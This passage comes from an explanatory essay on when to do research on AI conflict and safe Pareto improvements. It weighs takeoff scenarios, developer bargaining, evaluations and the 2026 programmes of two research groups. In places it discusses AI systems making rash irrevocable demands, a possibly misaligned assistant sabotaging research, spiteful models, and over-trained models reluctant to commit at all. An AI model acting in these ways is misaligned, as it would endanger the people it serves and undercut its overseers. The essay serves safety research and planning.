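Small changes in the estimates would alter this order, though. If the chance that binding precedes correction in a gradual takeoff were 0.2 instead of 0.15, that scenario would contribute 0.1 and come first. Moving just two percentage points of probability from the fast takeoff to the gradual one would make their contributions equal, at 0.078 each. Nobody can forecast takeoff that precisely, so the difference between them is no reason to ignore either scenario. The one-leader scenario would come first only if its chance of early binding rose from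 0.1 to about 0.26. The chance could be that high if Kokotajlo is right that even an actor without rivals nearby would be under pressure to commit early.

The remaining quantities can change the order again. Suppose lock-in would be equally bad in every scenario, but researchers would have years to do the same work later in a gradual takeoff and little chance to do it in a fast one.

| Scenario | Contribution to lock-in risk | Chance that present work fixes the policy | Share of that benefit later work wouldn't provide | Lock-ins averted per 10,000 |
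|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff with rivals | 0.09 | 4% | 80% | About 29 |
| Gradual takeoff with rivals | 0.075 | 6% | 30% | About 14 |
| One leader | 0.035 | 1% | 50% | About 2 |

If the 4% fell to 1% because developers in a fast takeoff were too rushed to use the research, the first row would drop to about 7 and the gradual takeoff would matter most.

On the original figures, present work lowers the risk of lock-in from 20% to about 19.6%. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how bad lock-in would be and on what else the same people could achieve. If they could instead cut the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by one percentage point, they should do that. Clifton and colleagues think the case for work on AI conflict is stronger for people who prioritize *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A reader who doesn't share that priority could accept every probability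 in the table and still reasonably work on something else.

### Could developers agree more easily than their successors?

Torges argues that knowing less gives today's developers an advantage over the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them. He illustrates the difficulty of agreeing on a common bargaining standard with two people who want to go to a concert together, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each would rather hear the other's choice than go alone, but each may hold out for their own. Developers choosing a common standard for their AI systems face the same problem if they know which standard favours whom.

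Suppose that any common standard gives 70 units to the side it favours and 30 to the other, and that each side gets only 10 if they don't agree on one. A developer that knows which standard favours it gains 40 by getting its way. If it thinks its first choice has only a 55% chance of favouring it, the two standards have expected values of 52 and 48. It then gains only 4 by getting its way, but loses at least 38 if the sides fail to agree. Torges points out that talking solves the second kind of problem much more easily.

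Human psychology may also help. Most people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the stakes, so they may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a larger share of a vast future. Torges also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators who know the full range of possible deals use tactics to get the one they prefer. Negotiators who don't know the range have to explore, so they may miss better deals but are less likely to end in stalemate.

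If this is right, the opportunity lasts only while developers don't know which standard would favour them, and AI advisers may soon be able to tell them. This ignorance could also lead developers to settle on a poor standard. But a mediocre standard that every system shares would still prevent the clashes that two good but incompatible standards can cause.

Developers probably can't write a bargaining rule directly into a system trained by machine learning, because the rule exists only implicitly in what the system has learned. They could instead agree on training environments, rewards, instructions for the people who rate a system's answers, or guidelines for high-stakes disputes. Torges thinks systems from separate developers are much more likely to clash. He cites the ultimatum game, in which average offers were usually 42–48% of the money among Western university students but ranged from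 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. He treats this only as suggestive evidence that different upbringings produce different rules.

Developers could also build one system together, so there would be no separate systems to bargain with each other. Torges prefers this in a close race but expects developers to choose compatible standards instead, because these need less administration and are largely self-enforcing. He knows of no case in which actors merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem.

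His own model doesn't guarantee an agreement of either kind. If one developer visibly chooses first, the other does best to follow. In a close race, each may fix its choice before seeing the other's, and if both release a series of systems, each may hold out, hoping the other will give way next time. Agreement is nearly assured only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may be about to dominate anyway. Leads on the main capabilities index now last weeks, so developers are closer to the close race, where agreement is uncertain.

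### What might be unsafe to leave to later systems?

DiGiovanni accepts that people can safely leave some of these problems to AI systems. But he has several reasons for not leaving all of them, besides his doubts about how well early systems would reason about commitment races.

One reason to start now is that credibility takes time to establish. If a cooperative commitment requires years of work on verification, even a very capable system that appears a month before it needs the commitment may be too late. DiGiovanni is unsure how important this reason is, but it would apply even if later systems reasoned perfectly. General alignment research can't easily replace this work, because a system that shares its overseers' goals may still be unable to prove what it will do.

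Developers also have to decide how cautiously to deploy AI systems before those systems can advise them on the decision. Even systems that are intent-aligned and rationally follow their incentives might end up in conflict, so DiGiovanni wants to know how large that risk is by default. Since decision theory may have no single right answer that all systems would converge on, he suggests that developers at least instruct their systems to be careful with decision-theory problems when the systems can't consult people. If the systems can consult people, those people have to know enough to give useful answers.

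He also mentions a fallback in case alignment fails. Developers with some influence over an AI system's goals and initial beliefs might make dangerous commitments less attractive to it. He is very uncertain how valuable this would be.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives the underlying argument that a system can become powerful enough for high-stakes disputes without being very good at bargaining. More experience might not fix this, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent. A system that mostly meets pushovers may learn to demand a lot, while one that mostly meets stubborn opponents may learn to compromise. Either could be highly capable and still be badly prepared for an unfamiliar opponent.

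The same essay says that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, so DiGiovanni's case for acting now depends on a small chance of a very large loss. Critics can reply that most of the theoretical work could wait if a short instruction could make later systems cautious enough to avoid irrevocable demands.

### The case for waiting

One commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026), who said they hadn't read all of it, asked why people who worry about powerful AI systems don't assume those systems could work this out for themselves. The commenter also thought the research was too specialized when so few people work on the conceptual side of alignment. The objection is partly that researchers' time would be better spent on other work, and it applies even if this research is sound.

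DiGiovanni replied that adoption of SPIs is likely but not certain, and that the stakes justify trying to make it more certain. He didn't expect this to be very persuasive by itself, because he wrote the agenda for readers who already share his organization's priorities. His reply shows that the work could have some value, but it doesn't compare that value with what the same researchers could achieve on alignment.

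A researcher who had long thought about SPIs made a different criticism. He had always ended up working on something else because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress, and he asked for a list of concrete situations in which SPIs should help. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios matter but was unsure exactly what the researcher had in mind. Without such a list, it is hard to estimate how likely current work is to change any policy.

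#### Would AI research assistants arrive in time?

AI assistants may soon be able to do the same research much faster. According to the announcement of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program*, an online course held in August 2026, current work on SPIs is equivalent to about 2.5 full-time researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that binding commitments become possible in three years and that assistants eventually make each researcher ten times as productive.

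| When useful assistants arrive | Progress before they arrive | Progress afterwards | Share made before they arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before binding commitments | 5 researcher-years | 25 researcher-years | 17% |
| One month before | About 7 researcher-years | About 2 researcher-years | 78% |

With a year's notice, researchers could do nothing for two years and lose only a sixth of the total progress, but with a month's notice they would lose most of it by waiting. A fast takeoff makes short notice more likely, because AI systems may become able to bind themselves soon after they become able to do the research.

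DiGiovanni already plans to leave some questions to AI assistants, including how an AI system's attitudes to decision theory affect its reasons for using SPIs. He expects two obstacles. People may be unable to tell whether an assistant's conceptual work is correct, and the training data and groundwork assistants need may not exist. In response, the Center on Long-Term Risk is building a benchmark to test how well models understand and reason about SPIs. DiGiovanni wants it to show which research tasks assistants can do alone and at which steps they should check with a person.

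For now, the group plans to use the benchmark internally rather than offer it to AI companies as a training target, because better general conceptual reasoning could also have dangerous uses. DiGiovanni worries less about sabotage by a misaligned assistant, since SPIs are supposed to benefit every party, including misaligned systems.

#### Do tests of today's models tell us enough?

The critic who asked why powerful systems wouldn't solve the problem also doubted that we can learn much about those systems by testing current models. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and saw no reason the method would work less well for this problem. But a system that can change its own weights or bind a successor may face incentives that no current model faces, so good test results today would offer little reassurance about such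 a system.

A bad result could still be useful because a model that recommends a rash commitment after reading a clear explanation of the danger gives its developer a specific error to correct, however future models behave. DiGiovanni also expects practice in designing and repeating the tests to help later. If the results are less informative than he hopes, he plans to put more effort into theory and preparation for AI assistants.

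### When is early work worth more?

Ord asked a more general version of this question in 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His main reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to deal with it. Someone who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may discover that another part mattered more, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

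He also gave four reasons for acting early:

- *Course setting* finds out which direction to take, and the benefits last longer if the change comes sooner.
- *Self-improvement* gives a person or organization skills that it can use for longer.
- *Growth* brings in people or money that can do more work later.
- *Serial depth* matters when each stage has to wait for the one before, as when builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next.

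Ord thought that work on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value as other work. He was least certain about serial depth. He allowed for some specific research early, mainly to learn whether a risk is credible, win academic respect or attract supporters.

His conclusions depended on his expectation that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. If a pool of researchers grows by 20% a year and an hour of early recruiting adds an hour of work, that gain grows to about 95 hours after 25 years, but only 1.7 hours after three. Some forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research within a year or two. On that timescale, growth has much less time to compound, and nearsightedness is a weaker reason to postpone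 specific research.

Nobody knows which commitments AI systems will be able to make or who will control them, and that uncertainty is still a reason to work on AI conflict now. The number of steps that must happen in order matters more as time gets short. An SPI proposal needs theory, then a clear explanation to developers, then their agreement, and then changes to training or deployment. If each stage takes six months, the work needs two years however many people join it. Adding AI assistants would speed up the theory more than the negotiations.

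### Which work suits which scenario?

The table below matches the main kinds of work to the scenarios in the calculation. The entries are judgements and could change with a different view of how takeoff would go.

| Kind of work | Fast takeoff with rivals | Gradual takeoff with rivals | One leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open | Most useful; exceptions and simple checks must exist beforehand | Useful, and developers can revise them | Useful if the leader's early rules persist |
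| Evaluations | Useful if developers test and correct models before takeoff | Most useful; developers can repeat them for each generation | Can reveal bad habits before the leader becomes dominant |
| Developer agreements | Possible mainly if negotiations start beforehand | Most useful; there is time to negotiate and test compatibility | Mainly useful for a peaceful contest over who leads |
| Theory | Useful if simple results are ready early | Useful, with time to correct mistakes | Mostly the leader's own task, if it can wait |
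| Preparation for automated research | Very useful if assistants arrive even slightly before binding | Useful but less urgent | Least urgent |

Keeping options open is useful in every scenario and requires the least knowledge of which one will occur. For example, a developer could write an exception to a ban on value changes without knowing whether takeoff will last weeks or years. But this isn't enough if the main danger is a war that breaks out before anyone uses those options.

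Agreements between developers depend most on how much time is available. Torges describes how compatible standards might arise by trial and error, even among developers who don't understand the underlying problem. For example, two companies might release systems that deal badly with each other, then adjust later releases until the systems cooperate. He thinks how likely this is depends heavily on how fast and how continuous progress is. Developers could learn the same lessons sooner from shared tournaments, or from training environments in which different companies' systems meet. Governments could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones in an isolated environment. Torges warns that such a rule might encourage developers to race to release first, because later developers would have to adapt to the first system's standard.

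### Could advice to wait make conflict more likely?

The simplest advice for developers is to postpone all binding commitments until people understand them better. DiGiovanni warns that interventions meant to keep SPIs possible might also delay commitments that would support them.

Promises of restraint face the same problem, because they may be useless if made after power has shifted. Suppose hasty demands create a 4% chance of disaster and the lack of timely promises adds another 2%. A rule against all early commitments might cut the risk from demands to 1% but raise the risk from missing promises to 6%, so the total would rise from 6% to 7%. A rule that delayed only the demands would lower the total to 3%.

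Developers would therefore gain a lot by distinguishing demands from promises, but the distinction may be hard to teach. A model trained on many examples of imprudent commitments might become reluctant to commit to anything. Evaluations should include cases where a model should commit promptly, so that developers can notice this side effect.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them. The group planned to study in 2026 how its proposals could backfire, under what conditions developers could safely adopt them, and which events would signal that the time had come. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves less time to act if progress is fast.

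### What are researchers doing in 2026?

The Center on Long-Term Risk began the year planning to turn its ideas about SPIs into concrete requests to AI companies. After outside participants at its February workshop asked for clearer concepts, it gave more weight to theory and evaluations. This was what Ord calls course setting, and it may have kept the group from asking companies for the wrong thing.

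Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are only part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's programme. In its review, the group sought $400,000, partly to hire one to three researchers to study the "personas" that language models adopt, one to study when to intervene, and a community coordinator. None of these posts was specifically for SPIs. Of the eight fellows who joined in June, the group assigned six to personas and one to SPIs. The August course, which took five to seven hours a week for four weeks, was meant to find more people, and the group said it planned to hire some for SPI research.

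The work on personas also bears on AI conflict. In 2025 the group studied whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful more generally. A spiteful system might start a damaging fight without having committed itself to one. The group has not published the results.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, has much more money. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. The $10 million would cover ten grants at the higher limit or 33 at the lower one. The call covers test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, the infrastructure agents use, and ways to oversee and control them.

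The call focuses on large populations of agents deployed by different owners, not on a few powerful systems that could bind themselves irrevocably. But its work on infrastructure includes stress-testing protocols for identity, reputation and commitment. Those tests could help with the verification problem, because an agent can't prove that it will keep a promise if others can't reliably identify it.

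In its advertisement for a new head, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation said that advanced agents were likely to become part of society much sooner than expected, so its research priorities might have to change. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would take the post in October. Gillian Hadfield, the chair of the trustees, said it was time to expand the foundation's work.

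The two organizations are closely linked. Macroscopic Ventures committed $15 million to the foundation in 2021, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page also lists it as a donor, so a change in its priorities could affect both. The foundation also helped fund the research on spite. In March, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), it held a seminar on SPIs with Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former fellow of the Center on Long-Term Risk. He now mentors the center's only 2026 summer fellow working on SPIs.
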